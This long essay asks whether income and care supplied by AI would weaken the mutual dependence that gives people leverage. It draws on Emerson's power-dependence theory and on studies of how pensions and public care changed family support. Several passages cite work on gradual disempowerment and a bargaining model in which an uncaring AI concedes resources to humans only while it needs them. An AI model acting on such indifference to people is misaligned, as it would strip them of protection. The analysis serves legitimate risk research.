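# Whether care and income supplied by AI would weaken the mutual dependence that gives people leverage

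## What is the argument, and where does leverage come from?

People have some leverage over their relatives, employers and governments because they supply things these others want, such as work, taxes, votes, company and help with children. AI systems already do some of that work. Many who expect AI to do most of it also expect governments or AI companies to pay people an income and look after them in illness and old age. Discussion of this prospect is usually about whether people would have enough to live on. Another worry is that people could have plenty and still lose their leverage, because nobody would lose much by ignoring them.

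The worry is puzzling because the help is real. A widow who lives with her daughter's family and minds the grandchildren might use a pension to rent a flat and stop putting up with a son-in-law she dislikes. By any ordinary measure, she is better off. But her daughter's family had a reason to listen to her, because they would have struggled without her. She now relies on a pension office that doesn't need her and would save money if she died.

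*Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025), a short blog post, applies this thought to basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, argues that people are more secure when others depend on them, whether they pay for work or do it. Bryson warns that people whom the payment disconnects from the economy become "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants", and that a payer who runs short of money can "cut off the spigot". The post describes this mechanism but does not test it.

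Gradual disempowerment is a slow and lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over human roles. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Institutions that can do without people's work and cooperation can drift away from serving them, so this loss can happen without any machine seizing power.

### Power as the other side's dependence

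The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out where such a hold comes from more than sixty years ago. For Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, it made no sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom, since a person who dominates one neighbour may defer to another. Power belongs to a relation, and it comes from need. Emerson wrote the idea as an equation:

Pab = Dba

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Power here means how much of B's resistance A could overcome. This potential shows only when A asks for something B would rather not give, so one side may have a great deal of power even in a relationship with no visible conflict.

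B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A supplies, which could be anything from oil to emotional support. It falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the expense and trouble of switching. An employee with other job offers close to home, for example, depends little on their current employer. Emerson claimed only the direction of each effect and left the exact function to be determined by measurement.

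Most relations run both ways, so each pair has two such equations, which can be unequal. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage. The average of their dependences is the cohesion of the relation. Power advantage and cohesion can change independently. Two casual acquaintances may be evenly matched, and so may two people who cannot manage without each other, but only the second pair can get much from each other. They are mutually dependent, meaning that each would lose something if the other withdrew. Outside help can end this mutual dependence without giving either side an advantage.

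A new alternative can shift the balance of power in a relationship when only one side has access to it. Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and meets only A, who now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate the games, without any of the children necessarily understanding why. AI could similarly give an employer an alternative to an employee without giving the employee an alternative to the employer.

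Emerson derived four ways in which a relation can return to balance when B depends more on A than A does on B. B can lose interest in what A supplies. B can find other suppliers, as house builders who face a single lender would welcome a new one. B can make A care more about the relation, usually by giving A prestige, which B can give easily. Or B can join forces with the others A might turn to, so that A has to deal with them as a group. Emerson counted organised labour as an example of this.

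He distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until the stronger party's demands hurt less. This makes an unequal relation more comfortable but need not make it more equal. So if people who live on someone else's provision are content, that is poor evidence about their leverage. Leverage here means the influence they have over another party because that party would lose something if they withdrew.

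People whom AI has made easy to replace can gain leverage by forming a coalition only if the members together control something the other party cannot get elsewhere. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) derives a similar limit in a mathematical model of bargaining between humans and AI. If the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal, however much the AI needs the input. A coalition that jointly controls the input avoids this result, but a union does not if machines can also do its members' work, because the machines are another supplier outside the union.

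### Exit and voice

A person's outside option is what they would have if the relation ended, and it depends on how easily they can get things elsewhere. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways a dissatisfied customer or member can respond. They can use exit, which is leaving, or voice, which is complaining in the hope of a change. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's framework into a game and found that the ability to leave is necessary for leverage but not enough.

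In their game, a government takes a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave and get E, accept the loss and get 0, or protest, which lowers her payoff, and see whether the government returns the benefit. Her continued loyalty is worth L to the government. If E is 0 or less, the government knows she will stay whatever it does, so it ignores her. If L is 1 or less, the government would rather keep the benefit and lose her. It returns the benefit only when leaving is better for her than accepting the loss (E is above 0) and her loyalty is worth more to the government than the benefit (L is above 1).

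Their example is East Germany in 1989. When Hungary opened its border with Austria that May, East Germans had a credible way out for the first time since the Berlin Wall was built in 1961, and a population that had seemed loyal filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. The regime eventually opened the Wall, which showed that it had always depended on its citizens but had been able to ignore them because they could not leave.

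In the same game, a person who lives on a state payment cannot easily give it up, and if she does, the government saves the money. Any leverage she has must come from other things the government wants from her. Clark and colleagues count political support and investment in the economy toward L, so she may still have some. Much of the argument about AI depends on how large L remains once a person's work, and the tax on it, are gone.

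### An example with invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows how one payment can both improve a person's position and weaken the relationship that protected her.

An elderly parent and an adult child can live apart or together. Apart, the parent has 10 units of well-being and the child has 40. Together they have 100, because they share a house, the parent minds the grandchildren, and the child does the shopping and nursing. Living together therefore creates a gain of 50. If they split the gain equally, each gets 25 more than they would have apart (their outside option), so the parent has 35 and the child has 65.

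Now the parent receives a pension. It is worth 30 to a parent who lives alone and pays for everything, but only 10 to one whose child already supplies food and a room. The parent's outside option rises to 40, and the total if they live together rises to 110. The gain from staying together falls to 30, and splitting that gain equally leaves each with 55.

| Situation | Parent's outside option | Child's outside option | Total if together | Gain from staying together | Parent ends with | Child ends with |
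|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pension | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Pension worth 30 to a parent alone | 40 | 40 | 110 | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| Pension worth 80 to a parent alone | 90 | 40 | 110 | −20, so they part | 90 | 40 |
| Pension of 80 stops after the tie has lapsed | 10 | 40 | no longer available | none | 10 | 40 |

The smaller pension lifts the parent from 35 to 55, partly at the child's expense. It also makes them less dependent on each other, since each would now lose 15 by separating, down from 25 before the pension. Their dependence is still equal, so the parent is at no new disadvantage, but the relation has lost some of what Emerson calls cohesion.

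Once the pension is worth more than 60 to a parent living alone, the parent and child do better apart. If it is worth 80, the parent has 90 and the child has 40, a total of 130, compared with 110 if they live together. They separate, and the parent is better off than she has ever been. Suppose the payer stops the pension after the child has moved away to a smaller house. The parent is left with 10, less than a third of what she had before there was any pension. She can't bargain with the payer because she has nothing to withhold from it.

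That last result assumes that a lapsed family tie is hard to restore and that the payer needs nothing from the parent. If the family could reunite at once, the parent would fall only to 35, so the harm depends on how hard the tie is to restore. The second assumption is hardly true of an elected government with many elderly voters. The equal split matters less. If the child bargained harder and kept nine-tenths of any gain, the parent would get 15 without a pension and 43 with the smaller one.

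Economists have modelled real families in this way. Pezzin and Schone (1999), in *Intergenerational Household Formation, Female Labor Supply and Informal Caregiving*, modelled a frail parent and an adult daughter bargaining over whether to share a home and how much caregiving and paid work the daughter does. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, argued that the outside option in a bargain between spouses need not be divorce, because a couple can stop cooperating and stay married, each falling back on a traditional role. If something similar holds for parents and children, a parent's leverage depends on how much her pension is worth to her in an unfriendly household, rather than on the invented figure of 30 for living in her own flat. Still, control over money does seem to matter inside families. Lundberg and Pollak (1996), in *Bargaining and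 Distribution in Marriage*, reviewed evidence that family behaviour depends on whether the husband or the wife receives the income.

### Three changes under one name

The phrase "AI will provide for people" covers three changes, and they move dependence in different directions.

AI may do the work that an employer or relative needed from a person. They then depend less on that person, who still depends on them just as much, and may depend on them more if every other employer has the same machines. In the invented family, suppose a machine minds the grandchildren so well that the child would have 70 living alone, while the household together still has 100. The gain from living together shrinks to 20, and splitting it equally leaves the child with 80 and lowers the parent from 35 to 20. The smaller pension also shrank the gain, but it raised the parent from 35 to 55, so we can't tell who lost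 just from the fact that the two depend on each other less.

AI, or its owners, may pay people an income. Like the pension, this income makes the recipient depend less on relatives and employers and more on the provider, meaning whoever controls the income or care she receives, while the provider does not come to depend on her. An employee whom the firm still needs gains leverage from the money, because she can afford to turn down bad terms. If the firm does not need her, turning them down gives her no leverage. Whom the recipient relies on also varies with the form of the income. Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson hopes humans can live on retirement income from what they own, under laws that all parties accept. A shareholder in that position relies on the courts to uphold property rights, while someone on a monthly grant relies on whoever sets the grant.

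AI may also care for people. A person who gets nursing, companionship and advice from an AI system depends less on relatives, friends and paid carers, and more on the company that runs the system. If she pays for the service herself, the company depends on her for revenue, but only slightly, because she may be one of millions of customers. If the state pays, the company depends on the state instead. Her relatives still depend on her as much as before, unless they also start getting companionship and advice from AI instead of from her. In that case she and her relatives depend less on each other, and the family can drift apart without putting anyone at a disadvantage.

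Public pensions are the best-measured precedent, but they provide only income. A pension does not make older people less able to look after children. Studies of pensions can therefore show how outside money affects family ties, but they are a much weaker guide to what happens when families no longer need anything older people can do.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument that provision by AI would cost people their leverage runs as follows.

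1. Provision from outside weakens the ties of need between people.
2. People whom others no longer need get less investment and attention from them.
3. Institutions such as firms and states follow the same logic as families.
4. AI can remove the need for people broadly, across most of what they now supply.
5. No other source of influence makes up for the loss.

On Emerson's account, premise 1 is almost true by definition, because people depend less on someone whenever they can get the same thing elsewhere. The open question is how much of a relationship rests on need. A daughter may visit because she wants her mother's company, which a pension can't provide.

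Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. In the invented family, the smaller pension weakened the tie but left the parent better off. Her position in the relationship worsened only when the child gained an alternative to her. So evidence that outside money weakens family ties would not show whether the recipients are worse off as a result.

Premise 3 extends the reasoning from households to states and economies. Kulveit and colleagues describe these as implicitly aligned with human interests, partly because they rely on human work and thought. The analogy with families could understate or overstate the risk of neglect. Relatives often love each other, and without that affection institutions would be quicker than families to neglect people they do not need. But states have elections and courts, which families lack, so a citizen whom nobody needs can still vote and sue.

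Mohseni assumes premise 4 and concedes that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. The model implies that the premise has to be about AI becoming independent of people, not just more capable. In the model, an AI that cares nothing for people gives them resources only to keep its own production going, and the share it gives is at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. Greater capability raises its output with and without human help in the same proportion, so capability alone leaves that fraction unchanged. A very capable AI that still needed people for a third of its output could still give them up to a third of the resources.

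As for premise 5, leverage in Mohseni's model comes not only from need but also from the damage people could do if bargaining failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an uncaring AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human cooperation and that people could destroy a further 5 per cent. The AI would concede up to 35 per cent of all resources to get a deal, and people would stay as well off as they were before AI only if that took less than 35 per cent. Once the AI needs nothing from people, their only leverage is the 5 per cent they could destroy, and that share shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the damage they can do. If AI remains a tool, everyone else bargains with the people who control it.

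Goodwill could replace lost leverage, since a provider who cares about people will support them without needing them. Economic growth could too, in a sense, by making people very cheap to support, although Mohseni replies that low cost gives an uncaring provider no reason to support them. Law is the more usual answer, but Mohseni responds that a law that still binds after people have lost their leverage needs someone to enforce it, so its protection depends on the enforcer's motive.

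## Did pensions replace the support that relatives gave?

Premise 1 is that provision from outside weakens people's dependence on one another. Public pensions test this on a large scale, because they reached people who had relied on their children for a home, money and nursing. A pension might replace some of that support, which economists call crowding out. It might instead lead relatives to give more, which is called crowding in.

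People made opposing predictions about how pensions would affect families before there was evidence to test them. Costa (1998), in *Displacing the Family*, recounts that a Massachusetts commission concluded in 1910 that pensions would have a disintegrating effect on the family. A dissenting opinion in the same inquiry was that children would be more willing to take in a parent who could pay part of the cost. The question mattered to many families, since about half of people over 64 in New York State in the late 1920s depended on relatives or friends.

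### A separate home

The United States paid pensions to Union veterans of the Civil War, and by 1910 a typical pension was about 30 per cent of a factory worker's average income. Costa used census and pension records to study how these men lived in retirement. In 1910, 20 per cent of the retired veterans in Costa's main sample lived in a household headed by a relative, usually one of their children, compared with 32 per cent of other retired men.

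Veterans might have differed from other men in health or wealth, so Costa also compared 361 retired veterans with one another, allowing for age, health, former occupation, property and number of children. Those with pensions 10 per cent larger were about 8 per cent less likely to live in a relative's home. On that estimate, pensions account for 60 to 100 per cent of the gap between veterans and other men.

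About 90 per cent of Union veterans drew a pension in 1910, averaging $172 a year. Confederate veterans got no federal pension, and southern states paid pensions to fewer than 30 per cent of them, averaging $47 a year. If army service itself had made men live apart from their children, Confederate veterans should have done so too, but among retired men born in the South, 38 per cent of veterans and 36 per cent of others lived in a relative's household. Among those born in the North, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent.

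Costa concluded that old people had long wanted to live apart from their children but had lacked the money. The share of retired men living in a relative's household fell from 46 per cent in 1880 to 22 per cent in 1940 and 5 per cent in 1990. More than half of that fall came before 1940, when Social Security, the federal pension, had barely begun. Costa attributes up to 86 per cent of the decline between 1910 and 1940 to rising incomes, though the same estimate gives nonsensical results for later decades. State pensions therefore do not seem to have had a special effect on whether old people lived with relatives, since money from other sources also led them to live apart.

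For older women the timing was different. *Widows Choose to Live Alone* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 1998) summarises a study of elderly widows by Kathleen McGarry and Robert Schoeni. In the 50 years before the Social Security Act of 1935, roughly 10 per cent of widows lived alone and 70 per cent lived with adult children, and these shares hardly changed. The share living alone then rose from 18 per cent in 1940 to 62 per cent in 1990, while the share living with adult children fell from 59 to 20 per cent. Using six censuses, McGarry and Schoeni attribute nearly two-thirds of the rise in living alone to Social Security and much less of it to smaller families.

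Widows with larger benefits may also differ from other widows in ways that affect where they live, which makes such comparisons difficult. Engelhardt, Gruber and Perry, in *Social Security and Elderly Living Arrangements*, avoided this problem by using a mistake in the law. For a time the benefit formula adjusted for inflation twice, so benefits rose quickly for some people born after 1910. Benefits then fell sharply for people born a few years later, as the government corrected the formula. People of nearly the same age therefore retired on quite different pensions, for reasons unrelated to their families.

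Widows' living arrangements were much more sensitive to benefits than earlier studies had implied, and divorced people's were even more sensitive. Engelhardt and colleagues calculated that a 10 per cent cut in benefits would move more than 600,000 independent elderly households into shared homes.

The study did not test whether relatives would take back a parent whose pension stopped, though that figure might suggest they would. It compared people born in different years, rather than the same people before and after a cut. In the invented example of the parent and child, the harm from losing a pension depended on how hard it is to restore a lapsed tie, which none of these studies measured.

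Extra income can also keep relatives living together. *Cross-national Differences in Intergenerational Family Relations* (Dykstra, 2018), a review centred on Europe, describes a change in Italy's social security system that raised fathers' incomes, after which more young men lived with their parents. Italian parents apparently liked having their sons at home and used the money to keep them there. Whether extra income leads relatives to share a home or live apart depends on what the recipients want, and most older Americans seem to have wanted privacy.

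### Money from children

Crowding out is easier to quantify when the support is cash, because we can measure how much less children send for each unit of pension. *Do private transfers 'displace' the benefits of public transfers?* (Jensen, 2004) studied a large increase in South Africa's state old-age pension. For each rand of pension, children living away from home sent 0.25 to 0.30 rand less, so the parent kept most of the gain. Unlike the American pensions, this one did not significantly change who lived with whom. It also had no significant effect on migration or work.

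Estimates from other countries vary widely. Nikolov and Bonci (2020), in *Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?*, reviewed studies designed to separate cause from coincidence. Of 29 studies that tested for crowding out, 23 found it and one found crowding in. For pensions, the median estimate of crowding out was 27 per cent, close to Jensen's, but 5 of the 14 pension studies found little or no effect or could not measure it precisely. The table compares Jensen's result with some of the extremes in the review.

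| Programme | Change in money from relatives |
|---|---|
| South Africa, state old-age pension | Down 25 to 30 per cent of the pension |
| Mexico City, payment to residents aged 70 and over | Down 86 per cent of the payment |
| Taiwan, allowance for elderly farmers | Down almost 92 per cent of the payment |
| Rural China, New Rural Pension Scheme | Little or no fall |
| Nepal, public transfers | Chance of receiving any money up by about 20 per cent |

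The Mexico City payment depended only on age and was about $60 a month, or 30 per cent of the income of those who qualified. If the estimate that relatives cut their support by 86 per cent of the payment is right, recipients gained about $8 a month and their relatives about $52. The evidence from rural Mexico conflicts. Galiani, Gertler and Bando inferred that the pension did not crowd out relatives' support, because extra spending and the earnings people gave up by working less added up to almost the whole pension. Amuedo-Dorantes and Juarez found crowding out, more for women than for men.

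In South Korea, the answer depends heavily on the comparison chosen. In 1999 the government extended the compulsory pension to people who were self-employed or had no job. People aged 59 or younger had to join. Those aged 60 to 65 could join, but officials did not contact them. Jung, Pirog and Lee's *Do public pensions crowd out private transfers to the elderly?* compared 993 people who were just under or just over 60 at the time. By 2005, 32 per cent of the younger group and 19 per cent of the older group drew a pension, typically $150 to $200 a month.

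The younger group was also about 6 percentage points less likely to receive money from siblings or from children living elsewhere. If the extra pensions caused all of that difference, it came from the people who had a pension only because of the age rule, about 15 per cent of the group after adjusting for other characteristics. Dividing 6 by 15 implies that a pension lowered these people's chance of getting money from relatives by about 40 percentage points, in a sample where 54 per cent got some. The same method gives a 42-point rise in the chance of getting information or emotional support through visits and other contact. A simple comparison of pensioners with everyone else would have missed both effects.

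Jung and colleagues also found no clear rise in pensioners' spending, but the data are too weak to support their conclusion that crowding out had largely cancelled the pension. The survey recorded whether relatives gave money, but not how much. The spending estimate has a margin of error of roughly $380 a month in either direction, more than twice the pension, so pensioners could have spent all of it. Even the 40-point fall is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of 84 points to a rise of 3. The evidence that visits and other contact increased is somewhat stronger, though the size of the increase is almost as uncertain.

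### Why the estimates differ so much

Whether pensions replace relatives' support may depend partly on why relatives give. In the altruism model, a daughter gives because she wants her mother to have enough money. Suppose she wants her mother to have $100 a month. Her mother has $60, so the daughter sends $40. If her mother then receives a $30 pension, the daughter sends only $10, and her mother still has $100. Crowding out is complete because the daughter's support falls by the full amount of the pension, even though she cares about her mother as much as before. A real daughter might let her mother keep some of the gain, and she might also have less to send because she pays contributions toward the pension.

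Now suppose the daughter sends the $40 because her mother looks after the grandchildren. With a pension, the mother needs the money less and can ask for more in return. The daughter may pay more, which would be crowding in, or make other arrangements and stop paying. This exchange model predicts that fewer parents will receive money, while those who still do may receive more or less than before.

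We can't tell from crowding out alone whether a parent lost or gained leverage. If the daughter gives from altruism, we can't infer how much influence her mother has over her from a fall in what she sends. If she gives in exchange for childcare, the pension strengthens her mother's bargaining position, much as the smaller pension did in the earlier example.

Nikolov and Bonci take the frequency of crowding out as a sign that altruism motivates many transfers. This seems to be weak evidence, because the exchange model also predicts that fewer people will receive anything. The two motives can also coexist. In work that the review describes, Cox, Hansen and Jimenez propose that relatives give mainly from altruism while the recipient is poor, and that exchange becomes the main motive as the recipient's income rises. That would fit Nikolov and Adelman's work in China, where crowding out was larger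 for poor households, but that is only one result.

A simpler reason is that a pension can displace only what relatives were already giving. If the pension in the altruism example were $80 instead of $30, the daughter would stop giving the $40 she sends, which is only half the value of the pension. One explanation for the odd result in Nepal is that relatives there were giving almost nothing before the pension.

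Estimates of how much public payments reduce family support tend to be small in rich countries. In the United States, Cox and Jakubson estimated that each extra dollar of public welfare reduced private transfers by 12 cents. Nikolov and Bonci suggest that a long history of public payments has gradually eroded informal support in such countries. If so, a low figure today could mean that public payments replaced much of that support long ago. A study that follows families for a few years after a reform cannot detect such a slow change.

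Some of the remaining variation arises because some researchers measure how much relatives give and others measure only whether they give anything. The 27 per cent median is a reasonable summary of what has happened so far, but a poor forecast for any particular country.

### Which children stopped helping

Care takes time and usually requires someone to live nearby, so it can change even when cash does not. China's rural pension is the clearest case. In 2000, fewer than 5 per cent of the rural elderly had a pension and about 48 per cent depended on family support, according to *Heterogeneous Effects of Income on Physical and Mental Health of the Elderly*. The New Rural Pension Scheme, which began in 2009, paid a basic 55 yuan a month from the age of 60. *Cognitive abilities, insurance decisions, and labor supply behavior* explains that people already over 60 did not have to contribute, but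 qualified only if at least one of their adult children had joined. They therefore relied on a child to get a pension that made them less dependent on their children's support.

Xi Chen of Yale University and co-authors compared parents on either side of 60, the age of eligibility for the pension. Once parents drew the pension, their sons became much less likely to live with them and more likely to migrate out of their home county. Daughters' living arrangements and migration did not change. The parents bought more healthcare and other services, which may have replaced some of their sons' help. They were also less prone to depression, so the change does not seem to have harmed the average parent. According to Chen, the fall in money and other transfers from children was very small compared with the pension.

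In South Africa, children sent less money and households stayed as they were, whereas in China, money from children hardly changed but sons moved away. Children may have cut back on whatever kind of support was hardest for them to give. For a rural Chinese son, that may well have been staying in the village when he could have earned more elsewhere.

European research seems at first to contradict the Chinese results. The OASIS survey questioned 6,106 people aged 25 to 102 in cities in Norway, England, Germany, Spain and Israel. *Welfare states do not crowd out the family* (2005) reports that older people received more help in total where public services were strong. After allowing for social structure, people's preferences and the availability of relatives, it found no substantial crowding out of family help. It calls this arrangement, in which families and the state both help, "mixed responsibility".

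Brandt (2011), in *Intergenerational Help and Public Assistance in Europe*, used a larger survey of about 30,000 people in eleven countries and separated whether children help their parents from how much time they spend helping. The survey asked about practical help such as housework, repairs, transport and paperwork. Respondents helped in 37 per cent of respondent-parent pairs in Denmark and 13 per cent in Spain. But helpers in Denmark and Sweden spent only two to three hours a week, while those in Greece and Italy spent about seven to nine. More children helped a little and fewer had to help a lot in countries where the state provided more, a pattern Brandt calls specialisation.

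The 13 per cent figure may understate how often southern European families help, because Brandt counted only help to parents in another household. Living with one's parents is much more common in southern Europe, and the parents who needed most help may often have been living with the child who gave it.

According to Dykstra's review, in countries with more social service workers, more children gave their parents practical help, but fewer helped them with bathing, dressing or eating. Services seem to have encouraged the first kind of help and replaced the second. Professional home care replaced care by daughters but not by sons, who had done less of it. In China, too, the children who cut back in response to the pension were those who had traditionally given more support, but there they were the sons.

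All these European comparisons have the same weakness. Denmark differs from Spain in its services, but also in wages, religion, housing and ideas about family duty, and eleven countries are too few to separate these influences. Reforms within a single country give better evidence.

### Reforms that supplied care directly

Scotland introduced free personal care at home for people aged 65 and over, while the rest of the United Kingdom did not. Researchers who used this difference reported seemingly opposite results. Hollingsworth, Ohinata and colleagues (2021) estimated that the reform reduced the chance of caring for someone in the same household, usually a spouse, by about 18 per cent. Those who continued gave fewer hours of care. Karlsberg Schaffer, in *The effect of free personal care for the elderly on informal caregiving* (2015), found that women became about 6 percentage points more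 likely to provide care.

The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different amounts of care. According to a summary by OHE, a health economics research organisation, people who took up caring after the reform mostly gave a few hours a week, while those who had been giving many hours cut back. This resembles the specialisation that Brandt described, but it follows a policy change in one country. *Does It Matter Who Cares for You?* (Hollingsworth, Ohinata and colleagues, 2022) looked at the people receiving care, and also found that both the number of people receiving unpaid personal care and the hours of it had fallen.

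Research on South Korea's long-term care insurance supports the same conclusion. Benefits depend on a score for how much help people need, so researchers can compare people just above and just below each threshold. *Long-term care insurance, informal care, and medical expenditures* (Kim and Lim 2015) found that public care replaced some hours of family care but did not stop families from giving it. *Essays on Health Economics* (Lim 2012) presents an earlier version of the study in more detail and shows that the effect depended on the kind of service. Children kept providing care when people with milder needs received paid home care, but institutional care reduced children's caregiving for people with greater needs.

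People apply for the Korean insurance because they are frail, and frail people need more care from everyone, so a simple comparison of users with non-users is misleading. *The Impact of Long-Term Care Insurance for Older Adults* reports that 60 per cent of users also received family care, against 12 per cent of non-users, and interprets this as crowding in, meaning that the insurance increases family care.

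The most recent American evidence shows some crowding in. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, expanded home care at different times in different states. In *Formal Long-Term Care Expansions and Their Ripple Effects on Family Care*, Zai (2026) used these differences in timing to study healthy people aged 40 to 70 whose parents might need care. After an expansion, they became 5 percentage points more likely to give some care, a rise of 14 per cent. The share helping with errands also rose by 5 points, and the share giving personal care rose by 2. These increases disappeared within two to three years, so Zai found no lasting crowding in or crowding out.

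*Unlocking intergenerational support* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese cities that piloted long-term care insurance with cities that did not. It reports that children in the pilot cities gave their parents 31 per cent less money and 3.6 per cent less care time, but visited 5.2 per cent more often. The pattern matches the Korean pension study, but there is reason to doubt that the insurance caused it. Money and visits changed among parents without disabilities, but not significantly among disabled parents, who had the most use for the insurance.

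Paid care does not always replace help from relatives or the state. In Israel, applicants for subsidised home care are randomly assigned to officials, some of whom are more lenient than others. *Impacts of home-care subsidies* (2025) uses this to study people who got the subsidy only because they had a lenient assessor. If the subsidy had freed their children from caring, the children might have worked or earned more, but the study detected no increase. The recipients became 5.2 percentage points more likely to die within a year (range 1.5 to 8.9). The paper suggests that the paid carers took over things these people had been doing for themselves.

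### What relatives still do

In the United States, pensions and rising incomes explain much of why older people stopped sharing homes with relatives, though a fifth of elderly widows still lived with adult children in 1990. Elsewhere, pensions replaced part of the cash that children sent, and public services replaced part of the heavy personal care that relatives gave. Families seldom stopped caring altogether. They mostly continued to help with errands and paperwork and to visit, and after several reforms they did more of this.

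Brandt's explanation is that organisations are good at technical tasks on a regular schedule, while relatives know what a person wants and can help at short notice. Evidence on Chinese carers fits this. *Who benefits from long-term care insurance?* reports that spouses and adult children who gave care had less limb and back pain after the insurance was introduced, probably because they did less lifting.

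However, visits are harder to keep up from a distance. *Family Spillovers of Long-Term Care Insurance* reports that in the United States, the children of parents with private care insurance are less likely to live with or near them and more likely to work full-time. Like the Chinese sons who left their home county, these children would find it harder to take over their parents' care again if the paid care stopped.

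People's reasons for helping relatives also differ where services are generous. Dykstra reports that people in southern and continental Europe most often say they help out of obligation, while northern Europeans most often say they enjoy it. Southern European parents who receive help from their children also tend to give something in return soon afterwards, apparently to avoid feeling indebted, but researchers did not find this in the Nordic countries. Premise 1 therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about need. With outside support, parents and children rely on each other less for money, housing and nursing, but they remain involved in each other's lives.

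Most of this evidence concerns what parents need from their children. Adult children may also need their parents less when public childcare lets them go to work without a grandmother's help, and this would reduce the parents' leverage. Dykstra reports that grandparents are least likely to look after their grandchildren every day in the European countries with the most generous childcare and parental leave.

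## Did relatives who were no longer needed get less, and who gained power?

Premise 2 is that people give less investment and attention to those they no longer need. Most research on pensions follows the older people who receive them, but to test this premise we have to look at the sons and daughters whose help the pension replaced. If parents had invested in these children partly because they expected to rely on them later, the children should have received less from their parents as a result of the pension.

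### Daughters in Indonesia

In some societies a daughter stays with her parents after she marries and looks after them in old age. In others a son does this, or the couple sets up its own home. Of the 1,235 ethnic groups whose traditional customs anthropologists have recorded, 71 per cent kept sons at home and 16 per cent kept daughters. The custom indicates which child the parents expected to need. Bau (2021), in *Can Policy Change Culture?*, used these customs to study new pension schemes in Indonesia and Ghana, and found that the schemes weakened the customs and reduced the schooling of the children who would traditionally have stayed with their parents.

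The explanation is that a child cannot make a binding promise to repay her parents for her schooling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secondary school costs a girl's parents 10 units and raises her lifetime income by 30. If she paid them 15 when they were old, everyone would gain, but a twelve-year-old cannot commit herself to that. If custom keeps her at home after marriage, her parents don't need the promise, because they will share her income anyway, and half of the extra 30 more than covers the cost. Once they have a pension, they may stop raising her to stay, and if she leaves, they get nothing back for her schooling.

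Loving parents might pay for her schooling even if she is going to leave. If they value each unit of her income half as much as a unit of their own, her extra 30 is worth 15 to them and they will pay. If they value it a fifth as much, it is worth 6, and they will pay only if she is going to stay. A pension should therefore reduce schooling only in families where the parents would not have paid out of affection alone.

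The customs seem to favour the child who stays. In Indonesia's 2010 census, girls' school enrolment relative to their brothers' was 1 to 2 percentage points higher in groups that kept daughters at home than in other groups. Over a whole childhood, this adds up to between 0.14 and 0.38 years of schooling.

In 1977 Indonesia introduced Astek, a compulsory savings scheme for employees of firms with more than 100 workers. Employees paid in 1 per cent of their earnings, employers added 1.5 per cent, and workers collected the total with interest as a lump sum when they retired at 55 or later. Astek covered nearly 2 million employees by the end of 1983, and the government expected it to cover 5.5 million by 1988. Bau estimates that about 23 per cent of children would have lived with a member if coverage had reached 5.5 million.

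Parents who joined Astek worked for large firms and probably differed from other parents in many ways, so Bau did not compare the two directly. The study combines three other comparisons:

- **Birth year.** A woman who was already 18 in 1977 had grown up before her parents could react to the scheme. One who was under 6, or not yet born, grew up with it.
- **Province.** Some provinces had many more Astek offices for their size than others, and people in those provinces were more likely to receive a public pension later.
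- **Custom.** Only parents from groups that kept daughters at home had been counting on their daughters in particular.

Bau measured the gap between women from these groups and other women born in the same province and year. If the theory is right, this gap should have changed more from older to younger women in provinces with many offices than in provinces with few. Better schools across the country, a boom in one province, or a nationwide decline of the custom would not produce that pattern by themselves.

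The Indonesian figures in the table cover women born between 1959 and 1985, and the schooling comparisons include about 4.8 million of them. Each figure is the estimated effect on a woman who grew up with the scheme in a province with average exposure to it.

| Group and outcome | Average in the whole sample | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, daughters: finished secondary school | 32% | −5 |
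| Indonesia, daughters: finished university | 5.6% | −1.4 |
| Indonesia, daughters: live with parents after marriage | 7.9% | −7 |
| Ghana, sons: finished primary school | 62% | −3.3 |
| Ghana, sons: live with parents after marriage | 11.6% | −1.5 |

Without the scheme, about five more of every hundred daughters from these groups would have finished secondary school. But education was spreading quickly in Indonesia, so younger women did not necessarily get less schooling than older women had.

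A fall of 7 points in living with parents can be consistent with an average of only 7.9 per cent, because the average includes women from every group and the census misses parents who live next door. Using a more detailed survey, Bau estimates that women from groups that kept daughters at home were once at least 13 points more likely than other women to follow the custom, compared with about 6 points now.

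The timing supports Bau's explanation. Women who were too old for secondary school in 1977 show no effect, and the shortfall becomes clear among those who were then 6 to 8 years old. The results for sons are less clear. Parents in these groups had not been counting on their sons, so the sons should have lost little schooling. None of the estimates for sons who grew up with the scheme shows a statistically significant fall. In the main version, though, the estimate for secondary school is about two-thirds as large as the one for daughters, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In two other versions it is close to zero. Daughters' clearest loss also shifts to primary school when Bau measures exposure by distance to the nearest office. There is good evidence that daughters lost some schooling, but the figure of 5 points is less certain.

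### How a custom can spread the effect

If 23 per cent of children lived with an Astek member, and no other family changed its behaviour, a 5-point fall overall would require a fall of more than 20 points in members' families. Bau considers effects of that size possible. But families outside the scheme may have changed too, because a custom depends on what other people do. A daughter can stay with her parents only if her husband agrees, which is less likely if his relatives have given up the practice. And as more daughters leave, neighbours have less reason to disapprove of those who do.

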